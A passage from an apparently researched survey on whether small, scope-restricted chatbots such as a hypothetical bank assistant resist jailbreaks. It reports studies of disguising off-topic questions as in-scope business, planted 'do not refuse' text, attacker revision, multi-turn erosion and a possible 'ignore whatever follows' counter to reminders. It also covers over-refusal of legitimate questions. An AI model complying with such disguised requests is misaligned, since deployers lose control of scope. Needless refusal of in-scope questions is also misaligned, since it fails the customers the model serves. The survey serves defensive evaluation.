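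Most of the attacks got that model to answer fewer than half of the GSM8K questions, even though only a system prompt restricted it. An attack's success rate had little to do with how accurate the answers were. For example, on the biology questions, retraining and PAIR succeeded about equally often but reduced accuracy by very different amounts. The pattern was similar for the 70-billion-parameter model trained to refuse, which suggests that the loss of accuracy doesn't depend on how the model was made to refuse.

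Rewriting the question doesn't seem to fully explain the jailbreak tax. Many-shot attacks leave the question alone and keep the answer intact, but the tax was still high when Nikolić and colleagues told the tree-search attacker not to change the core of the question. Perhaps the role play and invented stories around the question distract the model. In one example from the small model trained to refuse maths, several jailbreaks got a full worked solution with a mistake in the reasoning.

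The jailbreak tax, which is the accuracy lost when an attack bypasses a refusal, also varies with the target model. Nikolić and colleagues reworded maths problems to mention bombs or drugs, so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of them on safety grounds. PAIR and tree search then got answers more than 99% of the time, and no attack lowered accuracy by more than 26%. A deployer therefore can't assume that a tax measured for PAIR on one model will protect a different model.

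### Refusals, useless answers and correct answers

An attack success rate alone may not distinguish useless answers from correct ones. Lu, Guo and Kong (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs via Calibration*, report enough data to tell them apart. They attacked the same 70-billion-parameter model that Nikolić and colleagues had trained to refuse maths. Their attack used smaller models to adjust the large model's choice of each word. This requires control over how the model generates text, so a customer using a bank's chatbot couldn't do it. The percentages below come from subtracting their published rates.

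| Attack and questions | No final answer | Wrong answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main version, school maths | 1% | 11% | 88% |
| Weaker version, school maths | 30% | 12% | 58% |
| Main version, hardest competition maths | 20% | 61% | 19% |

"No final answer" includes replies that hit the length limit as well as refusals. On the hardest problems, a tester would report 80% success by counting any answer but 19% by counting only correct ones. The attack did little damage to accuracy on these problems, since the unrestricted model solved only 22% of them in the same tests. The tax was −8%, because 19 correct answers out of 80 is slightly better than 22 out of 100.

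Lu and colleagues attribute such negative taxes to the hardest questions dropping out, which raises accuracy on the rest. This can't be the whole explanation, because on the easiest competition problems the jailbroken model correctly answered 79% of all the questions, with those that dropped out counted in the total, while the unrestricted model answered 70%. Each test had only 300 questions, so chance may explain some of the gap, and small differences in tax don't deserve much weight.

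A bank worried about people using BankHelper as a free general-purpose assistant should look mainly at the last column. Someone who wants physics homework done will soon leave if the answers are usually wrong, though each wrong answer still uses computing time. There would also be little reason to use PAIR for free homework help, because Nikolić and colleagues ran it with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini writing the attacks, and anyone with access to that model could ask it the maths question directly.

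A bank worried about embarrassment should count every reply that isn't a refusal. A lewd poem from BankHelper would be embarrassing almost regardless of its quality. A bypass rate that relies on the prescribed answer format could understate this risk, because a screenshot of BankHelper starting someone's homework is embarrassing even if it never finishes.

Low accuracy after a jailbreak protects the bank only from people who wanted accurate answers. When a statement might bind the bank, a wrong answer can be worse than a correct one. For example, if a customer gets BankHelper to recommend a loan, a high jailbreak tax would make it more likely to misstate the interest rate.

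Even against those people, the protection may be weaker than these experiments suggest. PAIR stops when its judge labels a response as compliant, whether or not the answer is correct. An attacker who wants working code can run it and try again if it fails, although a student with a physics question usually can't check the answer so easily.

### Does the tax grow or shrink with the model?

Nikolić and colleagues compared Llama models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and found that most attacks reduced accuracy by similarly large amounts at every size. They concluded that more capable models don't lose less accuracy. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found that more capable models do lose less. They applied 28 jailbreaks to harmless biology questions and measured how much accuracy five Claude models lost. Haiku 4.5, the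 weakest at these questions, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Opus 4.6, with its reasoning set to maximum, lost 7.7%.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of attacks. Of the 28 jailbreaks, 19 encoded the question, and Zhu and colleagues found that Opus 4.5 could read codes that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. A model that can't read the question can't answer it, even if it doesn't refuse. But the jailbreaks without codes also lowered Haiku 4.5's performance much more than that of the stronger models, so decoding ability explains only part of the difference. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking for the answer under each jailbreak and kept the best result, much as a determined attacker would.

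The experiment measures only the jailbreak tax. Nobody had trained the models to refuse these questions, and most of the jailbreaks don't get past Anthropic's current filters. The results still give some idea of what to expect from BankHelper's 4-billion-parameter model, which is far weaker than any of the Claude models. Complicated codes would probably make it produce nonsense, as they mostly did with Mistral-7B.

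A light disguise may reduce accuracy much less than a heavy one. Zhu and colleagues found that jailbreaks that added more text tended to reduce accuracy more, with a rank correlation of 0.69. Wrapping a physics question in a sentence about bank business adds very little text. But the loss was larger on questions that needed reasoning, at 21.8% on the most demanding test and 12.0% on the one that mostly required recall. A disguise might therefore reduce accuracy more on a physics problem with several steps than on a request for a formula.

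The tax may be the wrong concern for a 1-billion-parameter model. The one that Delcourt and colleagues tested did little better than guessing on science and maths even before they restricted it, so a jailbreak can't reduce its accuracy much and a freeloader would gain little from using it. Its answers could still embarrass the bank. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model is much more useful, scoring 82.1% on GSM8K, so we can't assume its results apply to the smaller model.

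### Refusing one subject is not the same as staying on one

The models in *The Jailbreak Tax* refuse one subject and answer everything else, which is the reverse of BankHelper's job. A model trained to refuse school maths only has to recognise school maths, and its training questions are the same kind as the test questions. The trained 8-billion-parameter model's 95.1% refusal rate is therefore probably higher than an assistant like BankHelper would achieve, even without a jailbreak attempt.

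Training for a narrow job could also change the jailbreak tax. The small models kept their other abilities when they learned to refuse one subject, but a bank might train its model so heavily on customer service that the model gets worse at physics. Its physics answers would then be poor with or without a jailbreak. To measure the tax properly, the bank would have to compare the jailbroken model with both the original model and a version that had the same banking training but no training to refuse.

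The experiments also provide less evidence about small models with trained refusals than the list of models suggests. The comparison across sizes repeated the system-prompt experiment, so its 8-billion-parameter model had only been told to refuse in its system prompt. The main attack results for trained refusals come from the 70-billion-parameter model, as do those of Lu and colleagues. The small trained models are free to download from Hugging Face, where ETH Zurich's SPY Lab lists them under *Models and dataset used in paper "The Jailbreak Tax"*. Anyone could use them to test whether a maths question disguised as bank business gets an answer, and whether the answer is right.

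## Benchmark tests with requests disguised as in-scope ones

Lei and colleagues built a benchmark of off-topic requests disguised as in-scope ones, as when a physics question is made to look like bank business. Researchers who trained small models to stay in scope and then attacked them did not set out to test this disguise. The benchmark covered 20 downloadable models and six available only through their makers' services. Nearly all of them relied only on a system prompt to stay in scope, so most of the results show how well an instruction holds up, and a scope-trained model could do better or worse. Lei and colleagues also fine-tuned one small model to refuse off-topic requests, but afterward it refused far fewer of them.

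### How the benchmark builds a disguise

The assistants' system prompts follow a common pattern. BankHelper's has eight parts: an introduction, its role, what it may do, what it must not do, rules against prompt injection, the stock refusal, examples and a summary. Prompt injection means putting text in a model's input to try to override the deployer's instructions. BankHelper's rules include an instruction to discard off-topic requests bundled with banking questions, so its prompt already contains a warning about something close to the attack.

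The off-topic requests come from MMLU, the multiple-choice exam that Delcourt and colleagues also used. Lei and colleagues dropped subjects that depend on opinion, used a 7-billion-parameter model to filter out questions relevant to an assistant's job, and kept only questions of fewer than 30 words, including the answer options. Every assistant gets the same 3,351 remaining questions. The filter compared each question with only one randomly chosen assistant, so a few may be in scope for another. This probably matters little for BankHelper, because an exam question about accounting is unrelated to activating a card.

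A 70-billion-parameter Llama model then rewrote every question for each of the 21 assistants, producing 70,371 disguised requests in English. It wrapped each question in a long story about routine work in the assistant's field and presented the answer options as, for example, ticket labels or menu choices. In one published example, an assistant that books medical appointments refuses to convert a mixed number into a fraction, but does so when the number is presented as a customer's transaction in a compliance audit.

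The rewriting model also had to include text telling the assistant not to refuse. Each disguised request therefore both hides its real topic and pushes the assistant to answer, and the benchmark doesn't measure the two effects separately. They need different remedies, because an assistant that doesn't notice the real topic has to get better at recognising topics, while one that obeys the added text has to give more weight to the deployer's instructions.

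Many of the disguised requests may be out of scope even at face value. Sorting transactions for an internal audit, for example, is a job for the bank's staff rather than BankHelper. A model that applied its system prompt strictly could refuse such a request without detecting the exam question inside it.

GPT-5 wrote 50 in-scope questions for each assistant, and three people had to agree that each one was in scope. Like the off-topic questions, these are multiple-choice, so a model can't tell the two apart by format. This makes the test less realistic, because few bank customers ask multiple-choice questions.

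### How well the questions survive rewriting

A disguised question is a fair test only if the underlying request is unchanged. To check this, Lei and colleagues had a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model extract the core of each original and rewritten question and compare the two. The model found a match 98.55% of the time. They also report that the answer stayed the same in 98.97% of cases.

Results in an appendix are less reassuring. Five models with about 15 to 70 billion parameters answered both the original questions and the BankHelper versions, and their two answers matched only 73% to 77% of the time. Their accuracy fell from 81–85% on the originals to 67–71% on the BankHelper versions. Either the rewriting damaged more questions than the Mistral judge flagged, or the long stories distracted the models.

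If distraction explains the whole loss of accuracy, the loss is a jailbreak tax of about 15% to 17% by Nikolić and colleagues' formula. That is far below the 91% they measured for PAIR on school maths, though the models and questions differ. Someone who used this sort of disguise on a large model would still get mostly correct answers. Lei and colleagues didn't measure the loss on small models.

Garbling a question is a smaller problem when counting refusals of off-topic requests than when testing harmful ones, because a garbled physics question is still not a banking question. *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety* (2026) rewrites harmful instructions as routine operations, and warns that unless a person checks each rewrite, a model may be complying with text that no longer asks for anything harmful.

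### What the small models refused

The table shows the English results for the seven small models, with step-by-step reasoning switched off in models that have it. All figures except the score are percentages.

| Model | Refused in-scope | Refused plain off-topic | Refused disguised off-topic | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 26.17 | 36.69 | 2.20 | 30.78 |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 18.38 | 18.53 | 0.95 | 17.40 |
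| Qwen-3 4B | 1.52 | 59.57 | 9.10 | 50.92 |
| Phi-4-mini (4B) | 32.76 | 35.06 | 40.95 | 48.56 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 12.48 | 98.96 | 45.95 | 79.28 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.48 | 25.47 | 1.62 | 23.84 |
| Ministral 8B | 25.05 | 70.09 | 5.99 | 50.47 |

Lei and colleagues' operational safety score is the harmonic mean described earlier. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted 81.62% of in-scope questions, and its two off-topic refusal rates average (18.53 + 0.95) / 2 = 9.74%. Its score is therefore 2 × 81.62 × 9.74 / (81.62 + 9.74) = 17.40.

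The combined score can mislead in practice too. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 71.89 while refusing only 16.35% of disguised requests.

On average, the seven small models refused 49% of plain off-topic requests and 15% of disguised ones. For every model except Qwen-3 8B and Phi-4-mini, the disguise eliminated about 85% or more of the refusals.

Some of these models had little scope refusal for a jailbreak to weaken. Llama-3.1 8B answered about three quarters of the plain off-topic questions despite a long system prompt forbidding it, so users usually didn't need a jailbreak to get an off-topic answer. Qwen-3 1.7B refused legitimate questions about as often as plain off-topic ones, so its refusals don't seem to depend on the topic.

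Phi-4-mini's fairly high refusal rate on disguised requests is little evidence that it can recognize them, because it also refused a third of the in-scope questions and refused disguised requests more often than plain ones. In Hindi, it refused 98% of disguised requests and more than half of the in-scope questions. A bank couldn't use an assistant that refuses so many in-scope questions.

The two smallest Qwen models and Ministral refused in-scope questions more often than disguised off-topic ones. A plausible reason is that the disguised requests included text telling the assistant not to refuse, while the in-scope questions did not.

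Qwen-3 8B is the only small model that clearly resisted, and it still answered 54% of the disguised requests. It refused 45.95% of them in English, 45.92% in Chinese and 46.80% in Hindi, the three languages that Lei and colleagues tested. Most other models' refusal rates varied much more between languages, and so did Qwen-3 8B's with reasoning switched on. The consistency may be genuine, but the translated results should not count as strong independent confirmation until someone repeats them.

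### Model size and reasoning

Lei and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust, with some exceptions, and that small ones "fail catastrophically". This is right for the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, but size explains much less above that. In English, Qwen-3 8B refused more disguised requests than the 14B, 30B, 32B and 235B versions did, and the 235B version refused only 28.70%. In Hindi, the 235B version refused 61.57%, more than the 8B version did.

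Other families show no consistent pattern either. Llama's refusal rate on disguised requests rose only from 1.62% at 8 billion parameters to 4.21% at 70 billion. OpenAI's two open models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, both refused about 35%. Mistral's 8-billion-parameter model refused 5.99% and its 24-billion one 76.44%, though both also refused about a quarter of in-scope questions. How a developer trained a model probably matters at least as much as its size. Even the Qwen models differ in training as well as size, because the 4B, 30B and 235B models were released later than the rest.

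Reasoning mode, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, had very different effects on different Qwen models. The table shows the percentage of off-topic requests each model refused in English.

| Qwen-3 model | Plain, reasoning off | Plain, reasoning on | Disguised, reasoning off | Disguised, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 36.69 | 9.94 | 2.20 | 3.35 |
| 1.7B | 18.53 | 2.98 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
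| 4B (two separate models) | 59.57 | 92.14 | 9.10 | 49.07 |
| 8B | 98.96 | 47.69 | 45.95 | 5.91 |
| 14B | 98.64 | 60.54 | 16.35 | 5.40 |
| 30B (two separate models) | 81.89 | 99.52 | 23.95 | 93.10 |
| 32B | 96.52 | 37.91 | 17.49 | 3.92 |

Lei and colleagues infer that reasoning makes models more susceptible, perhaps because it helps them justify accepting the request. The averages support this for plain requests but not for disguised ones, where the average refusal rate across these seven sizes rose from 16.6% to 23.1% with reasoning.

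The rise comes almost entirely from the 4B and 30B models. For those two sizes, Qwen's developers released one model trained to reason and another trained to answer directly, while the other five sizes each have a single model that can do both. In those five, switching reasoning on always reduced refusals of plain requests and never greatly increased refusals of disguised ones. The two specialised reasoning models did much better than their counterparts, so the difference may come from their training rather than from reasoning itself. A bank choosing a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model should probably try the reasoning version, although it refused 11% of in-scope questions and needs extra computing time to write out its reasoning.

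Two flagship commercial models of 2025 did best. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 99.19% of disguised requests and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 refused 95.24%, while both accepted about 95% or more of in-scope questions. A system prompt alone can therefore be enough for a model to refuse most disguised requests and still accept in-scope ones, at least against this set of disguises. OpenAI's GPT-5 refused only 63.35% of disguised requests. Surprisingly, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 77.96% of disguised requests but only 7.90% of plain ones. Perhaps it treated a plain exam question as harmless and the elaborate story as an attempt to manipulate it.

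As of October 2025, Lei and colleagues' public leaderboard listed only models from their paper. There seem to be no published results on newer small models, or on models that others fine-tuned to pass this benchmark.

### Corrections to the published figures

Several of the paper's summary figures don't match its tables. Lei and colleagues write in their introduction that models on average miss 12.24% of plain off-topic requests and 70.72% of disguised ones. The 12.24% figure is the average for only three large models, Llama-3.3 70B, Qwen-3 235B and Gemma-3 27B. Those three missed 82.96% of the disguised requests, which is 70.72 percentage points more than the 12.24% they missed of the plain ones.

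According to the paper's results section, models accept about 92% of in-scope questions and refuse about 64% of off-topic ones. But the twelve models in the main English table accept an average of 88.2% of in-scope questions, and refuse an average of 69.7% of plain off-topic requests and 25.8% of disguised ones.

The Chinese and Hindi scores for the Gemma and Phi models also don't follow from the formula. Lei and colleagues say that Gemma-3 12B "collapses" to 13.9 in Chinese, but the formula gives 38.9 from its published rates. Phi-4-mini, the only small model affected, should score 64.3 instead of 58.3 in Chinese and 59.1 instead of 64.0 in Hindi. These errors affect only the combined scores, which is another reason to rely on the separate refusal rates.

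### Which instructions help

A deployer who can't retrain a model can still rewrite its system prompt. Lei and colleagues tested this on five models of about 15 to 70 billion parameters, starting with the first part of the prompt and adding the other parts one at a time.

Adding the fifth part of the prompt improved refusal of disguised requests more than any other step in four of the five models. In BankHelper's prompt, this part contains the rules against prompt injection. Adding it raised the 24-billion-parameter Mistral model's refusal rate from 31% to 72% and Gemma's from 4% to 21%. Explicit rules about attacks seem to help, though nobody tested them without the first four parts.

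Longer prompts didn't always work better. When Lei and colleagues added the examples, four of the five models refused slightly fewer disguised requests. Llama-3.3 70B refused at most 5% of disguised requests with every version of the prompt. Mistral accepted fewer in-scope questions as the prompt grew, from 91% with the first part alone to 72% with all eight parts.

How often a model refuses disguised requests also depends heavily on which assistant it plays. Llama-3.3 70B refused 68.92% of them as HRHelper, a human-resources assistant, but only 4.21% on average across all 21 assistants. If both figures come from comparable tests, the other 20 assistants averaged about 1%. A bank therefore can't use a model's benchmark average to predict how often its own assistant will refuse such requests.

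### What happens after one success

Customers can keep talking after they get an off-topic answer. Lei and colleagues tested this situation with HRHelper on five models of about 15 to 70 billion parameters. Each conversation began with a disguised request that the model had already accepted, followed by another off-topic request, either plain or disguised.

After one disguised request succeeded, a second was much more likely to succeed. Llama-3.3 70B's refusal rate on disguised requests fell from 68.92% to 2.79%, and Mistral's from 92.92% to 29.17%. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen model held up best, falling from 94.89% to 69.54%. Results for undisguised off-topic requests were mixed. Llama's refusal rate fell from 99.60% to 52.99%, while Mistral and Gemma still refused about 99% of them.

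This may happen because the model treats its earlier answer as a sign of what it is supposed to do. A long conversation alone could also weaken the instructions, but seems to have less effect on plain requests. When Lei and colleagues put ordinary banking questions before a plain off-topic one, Gemma and Mistral switched from refusing to answering only 3% to 6% of the time, and Qwen never did. Disguised requests succeeded more often after such questions, especially with Gemma. These tests used BankHelper instead of HRHelper, so the comparison is rough.

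Lei and colleagues didn't run either test on a small model. Small models that accept nearly every disguised request on the first attempt can't get much worse, so the effect would matter most for a model like Qwen-3 8B.

### Reminders placed after the customer's message

Lei and colleagues also tried two short reminders, which the deployer's software adds after the customer's text. The first, P-ground, tells the model to forget the text above, focus on the system prompt and then decide whether to respond. The second, Q-ground, tells it to write the closest minimal version of the question before deciding. If BankHelper reduces a long story about an audit to "How fast is a stone falling after two seconds?", the question should be easier to recognize as off-topic.

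P-ground raised Llama-3.3 70B's refusal rate on disguised requests from 4.21% to 85.43%, and the model still accepted 98.29% of in-scope questions. Q-ground raised the refusal rate only to 37.09%. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen model's refusal rate rose from 23.95% to 96.80% with P-ground and to 73.26% with Q-ground, and the model accepted slightly more in-scope questions with either than with neither.

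The Llama model could probably recognise the off-topic questions but answered them because it followed the most recent instructions, including the ones telling it not to refuse. With a one-line reminder, it refused most of them and still answered nearly all the legitimate questions, which would be unlikely if it couldn't tell the two apart. A small model may fail for the same reason, or it may be unable to recognise disguised questions as off-topic, in which case a reminder would help much less.

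The reminders can also make a model refuse too many in-scope questions. With P-ground, Gemma-3 27B accepted only 37% of them, down from 74%. Google's small commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, fell from 97% to 57%. Mistral did well with P-ground in English but accepted only 19% of in-scope questions in Hindi.

Lei and colleagues tested both reminders only on open models of about 15 billion parameters or more and on two commercial models. The model that disguised the requests also wasn't trying to get past a reminder. An attacker who suspected there was one could tell the assistant to ignore whatever follows, and nobody has measured how well the reminders would work against that. They take very little effort to try, though, so a bank should test them on its own small model and include plenty of ordinary customer questions.

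### Attempts to change small models

Lei and colleagues tried two stronger interventions on small models. One was activation steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. To find the numbers, they wrote a reversed system prompt that told the model to refuse in-scope requests and answer off-topic ones. They ran 15 in-scope questions under both the real and reversed prompts, subtracted the reversed-prompt activations from the real-prompt ones, and added up the differences. They then tried the result at many layers and strengths and reported the best setting.

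| Model and assistant | Refused in-scope | Refused plain off-topic | Refused disguised off-topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B, BankHelper | 20% → 20% | 70% → 98% | 0% → 6% |
| Ministral 8B, MediScheduler | 23% → 35% | 86% → 100% | 0% → 39% |
| Qwen-3 4B, BankHelper | 3% → 9% | 50% → 70% | 24% → 45% |
| Qwen-3 4B, MediScheduler | 6% → 6% | 78% → 88% | 5% → 17% |

Steering raised the combined scores of these small models by 10 to 17 points, although Lei and colleagues say it "provides little benefit". The benefit was small only for Phi-4, which has about 15 billion parameters. Most disguised requests still succeeded after steering, and the results may somewhat overstate how well it works. The published percentages are consistent with test sets of about 35 in-scope questions and 64 off-topic requests of each kind, and picking the best of many settings on such small sets tends to select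 some that scored well by chance.

The steering direction may not represent what Lei and colleagues intended, either. Adding it should push a model towards the real policy, yet Ministral did best when they subtracted it. A model should answer in-scope questions under the real prompt and refuse them under the reversed one, so the direction probably mixes "follow the policy" with "answer the question". Subtracting it may simply have made Ministral more likely to refuse, which would fit the rise in refused in-scope questions on MediScheduler, the appointment-booking assistant.

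The other intervention, scope training, comes closest to testing how a small trained model handles disguised requests. Lei and colleagues fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 examples, half in scope and half off-topic, from ten assistants. They trained it to respond to off-topic questions with a fixed refusal and to in-scope questions with the answer it had given without a system prompt.

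The training backfired, and the model learned to answer nearly everything. Its refusal rate fell from 59.57% to 2.91% on plain off-topic requests and from 9.10% to 6.40% on disguised ones, while its acceptance rate for in-scope requests rose from 98.48% to 99.71%. The same method had mixed results on Gemma-3 27B, whose refusal rate fell from 94.22% to 53.58% on plain requests but rose from 18.21% to 35.48% on disguised ones.

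The training itself failed, leaving almost no refusals for the disguises to overcome. One possible cause is that the model learned to ignore the system prompt altogether, because the in-scope targets trained it to answer as it would without one. Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals without teaching a model to ignore the system prompt. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning on medical questions left Llama-3.1 8B complying with about a third of harmful requests.

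The result conflicts with Yunis and colleagues' finding that a few hundred varied examples usually taught Mistral-7B to refuse plain off-topic requests. But they trained each model for one fixed job, as a bank would. Lei and colleagues tried to train one model to follow the differing policies of many assistants, which is harder. Their failure doesn't show that training BankHelper for its single job would go wrong, but it is a reason for the bank to compare refusal rates before and after training, even on plain questions.

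### Attackers who revise their disguises

In the main benchmark, Lei and colleagues tried each disguised request once and didn't revise it after a refusal. In *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that use software tools, an attacker model writes each new message after reading the assistant's last reply and can change its approach when the assistant refuses.

Revising a disguised request can make it more likely to succeed. In *Intent Laundering* (2026), harmful requests reworded to remove suspicious language succeeded against Google's Gemini 3 Pro 78.5% of the time after one revision and 93% after five. Lei and colleagues got both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 to answer an off-topic coding question by transforming the request further, although Opus had refused 95% of the standard disguises. They withheld the details of this attack and did not report its success rate.

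The single-attempt figures therefore probably overstate how well a small model would resist a persistent customer. Even Qwen-3 8B, which answered 54% of disguised requests, would answer at least one of two independent attempts about 79% of the time.

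## Whether scope refusal and resistance to harmful-request jailbreaks go together

Most jailbreak tests of small models use harmful requests, such as asking how to make a weapon. A bank choosing a model for BankHelper can find plenty of scores from those tests but hardly any for physics questions disguised as bank business. If models that resist one kind of attack also resisted the other, the bank could rely on the existing scores.

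There is a good argument that resistance should carry over at least from off-topic requests to harmful ones. Nearly every request on the standard lists of harmful requests is outside BankHelper's scope. Let D be the set of relevant queries, as before, and H the set of harmful ones. If D and H don't overlap, a model that refuses everything outside D also refuses everything in H. The model doesn't need any notion of harm to do this, and the bank doesn't have to foresee every way of misusing a chatbot.

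The argument doesn't work in reverse, because a model that refuses every harmful request could still answer every physics question. Arguing from scope to harm also requires that D and H not overlap, and for a bank's assistant they overlap a little. "How much cash can I pay in before the bank has to report it?" is a general question about accounts, but the person asking may be laundering money. The overlap would be much bigger for a chemist's assistant. The argument also assumes that the model can tell what lies outside D, which can only be established by testing.

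### A filter that compares the request with the system prompt

Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, came closest to testing the argument, but they put a filter in front of the model instead of training the model to refuse. They trained two small classifiers that each read a system prompt and a user's message and estimate the probability that the message is off topic for that prompt. The deployer picks a threshold, and the software rejects any message that scores above it.

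One of the classifiers, the bi-encoder, builds on an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It has 33 million parameters, less than a hundredth the size of BankHelper's model. It processes the system prompt and the message separately, with added layers that relate the two, then joins the results and classifies the pair. The cross-encoder joins the two texts before processing them.

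A deployer has no customer messages to train on before launch, so Chua and colleagues had GPT-4o write over 2 million pairs of system prompts and messages, half of them on topic. They varied the subject, length and style, and included edge cases such as very short messages. The main experiments used only a small part of this data.

They then took harmful prompts from other researchers' collections and paired each with a random system prompt from their own data. The table shows the share of off-topic or harmful messages that each classifier caught.

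| Test messages | Bi-encoder | Cross-encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Off-topic messages written by GPT-4o | 95% | 99% |
| JailbreakBench | 82% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 99% | 83% |
| TrustLLM | 97% | 78% |
| Harmful prompts specific to the local context | 86% | 74% |

So classifiers trained only to judge relevance caught most harmful requests, as expected from the argument. Of the GPT-4o messages they flagged, 99% were off topic, so they weren't just rejecting everything.

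The cross-encoder was almost perfect on GPT-4o's messages and nearly as good on other language models' messages, but it missed between 17% and 32% of the harmful prompts. A harmful prompt paired with a random specialist assistant is usually off topic, so a good scope filter should have caught nearly all of them. Messages that language models write to order are apparently easier to classify than messages from elsewhere, so synthetic tests may overstate how well a filter works.

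The JailbreakBench result is harder to interpret than it looks because the collection contains harmless requests as well as harmful ones. 84% of the messages that the bi-encoder flagged were correctly flagged, but Chua and colleagues presumably counted the harmless requests as ones to accept when they calculated that figure. A harmless request for a blog post is just as off topic for a random specialist assistant as a request for a bomb recipe, so a perfect scope filter would have rejected both. If there were about as many harmless requests as harmful ones, the bi-encoder let through roughly 84% of the harmless ones. In that case it may have been reacting to something other than scope, such as threatening subject matter or strange wording. A bank that used such a filter could block requests for bomb recipes but would still let through harmless off-topic requests, such as questions about physics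 homework.

The random pairing also means nobody wrote these prompts to fit the assistant that received them. This matters because disguising harm and disguising an off-topic request can affect a scope filter in opposite ways. For a banking assistant, a harmful request wrapped in a spy story sounds even less like banking than the plain request. A physics question wrapped in a story about a bank audit is full of banking words, so a filter that compares meanings could easily accept it.

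*OffTopicEval* tested disguises like that on models, but there seems to be no comparable published test of a filter. A bank could run such a test with little computing power, since the bi-encoder takes about 0.03 seconds per message on an old graphics card.

### Training a model to follow a topic

*CantTalkAboutThis* (2024), from NVIDIA, applies a similar idea to the model itself. The training data consists of conversations that stay within the topics set by a system prompt, plus "distractors", messages that try to pull the conversation elsewhere. After fine-tuning on this fairly small synthetic dataset, models did very well compared with strong general-purpose models on a small set of distractors that people had checked and labelled.

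The NVIDIA researchers also report that topic-following can help with safety alignment and content moderation. Their claim concerns a trained model, which is closer to BankHelper than a separate filter is, but it isn't evidence that the model would resist a determined attacker.

The researchers acknowledge that synthetic distractors are easier to detect than human-written ones and fit less naturally into a conversation. A disguised request is written to fit in, so a model trained only on clumsy changes of subject may be badly prepared for it. They suggest building a training set of human-written distractors.

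### What scores on harmful requests can tell a bank

Wang and colleagues provide the largest set of jailbreak scores for small models. They tested 63 models from 15 families, ranging from 100 million to 7 billion parameters, on 70 harmful questions in 14 categories. Five of their eight attacks require the model's weights or other internal information, and the other three need only ordinary messages. Averaged over the attacks, 47.6% of the models had an attack success rate above 40%.

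Size had little to do with how well a model resisted harmful-request jailbreaks. Training data and methods mattered more, and the Qwen and Gemma families did relatively well. Lei and colleagues also found that size was a poor guide to how models above about 2 billion parameters handled off-topic requests. A bank therefore has to test the specific model it wants to use, but these findings don't show that the same models do well on both tests.

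Some models are good at refusing harmful requests but bad at refusing off-topic ones, or the reverse. Llama-3-8B refused most plain harmful requests in Zou and colleagues' tests, while its successor, Llama-3.1 8B, answered most of Lei and colleagues' plain off-topic questions. Mistral-7B, by contrast, complied with more than half of plain harmful requests, yet Yunis and colleagues could train it to refuse plain off-topic ones. These experiments used different judges and, for Llama, slightly different models, but those differences are unlikely to explain such large gaps.

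Even among harmful requests, a model that reliably resists one kind may not resist another. In Wang and colleagues' survey, 80% of attacks involving illegal activity succeeded against one 2-billion-parameter model, a Gemma variant with an unusual architecture, compared with 20% of those involving hate speech. A model could have a good average across harmful requests despite a weakness like that, so the average seems unlikely to predict how well it refuses off-topic physics questions.

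A bank could also be misled if it chose a training method from these scores. In the survey, models trained by supervised fine-tuning usually resisted attacks 10% to 40% better than those trained by direct preference optimization. But when Yunis and colleagues attacked models trained to refuse off-topic requests, direct preference optimization generally held up better than fine-tuning. The comparison is loose because the surveyed models had been trained for general use, not specifically to refuse. Still, the bank evidently can't assume that the methods rank the same way for scope refusal as for resistance to harmful requests.

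*EASE*, by Shi, Wang and colleagues, found that ordinary refusal training taught models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters to turn down straightforward harmful requests but left them vulnerable to harder jailbreaks. Fine-tuning Mistral-7B to refuse off-topic requests had the same weakness.

Shi and colleagues address this by teaching the small model to reason about a request before deciding whether to refuse it. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model reads harmful requests along with the relevant safety policy and writes out its reasoning, which the small model learns to reproduce without seeing the policy. Because reasoning about every message would be slow, they then teach the small model when to reason. They run the ordinary refusal-trained model on 10,000 jailbreak prompts to find the kinds that get past it, and train the small model to reason about 1,500 of these and to handle 2,750 ordinary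 or plainly harmful requests directly.

This reduced the success rate of jailbreaks by up to 17% compared with refusal training alone. A bank could try the same method, replacing the safety policy with its scope policy and the jailbreaks with disguised requests. This may work, because the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to reason refused far more disguised requests than its counterpart trained to answer directly. But the reasoning data would have to be about scope, because a model trained to check whether a request is dangerous will correctly classify an off-topic question about a falling stone as harmless.

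### What training for a job does to harm refusal

Fine-tuning a small model only on banking data, without training it to refuse off-topic requests, could weaken the refusals it already has. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) measures this effect in three models of 1 to 2.6 billion parameters, fine-tuned for healthcare, law or finance. The table shows the share of 200 plainly worded harmful requests that each model failed to refuse, averaged over three training runs.

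| Model | Before fine-tuning | Healthcare | Law | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1B | 100% | 97.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 1.5% | 11.8% | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.5% | 13.3% | 10.2% | 11.2% |

TinyLlama refused no harmful requests even before training. For the other two models, the average increase was only 3.3 percentage points, including a second set of runs in which Paramkusham added misleading statements to the training data. Healthcare data did the most damage to Gemma. *RefusalGuard* found greater damage in Llama-3.1 8B after medical training, so the small average increase may not hold for other models and training setups.

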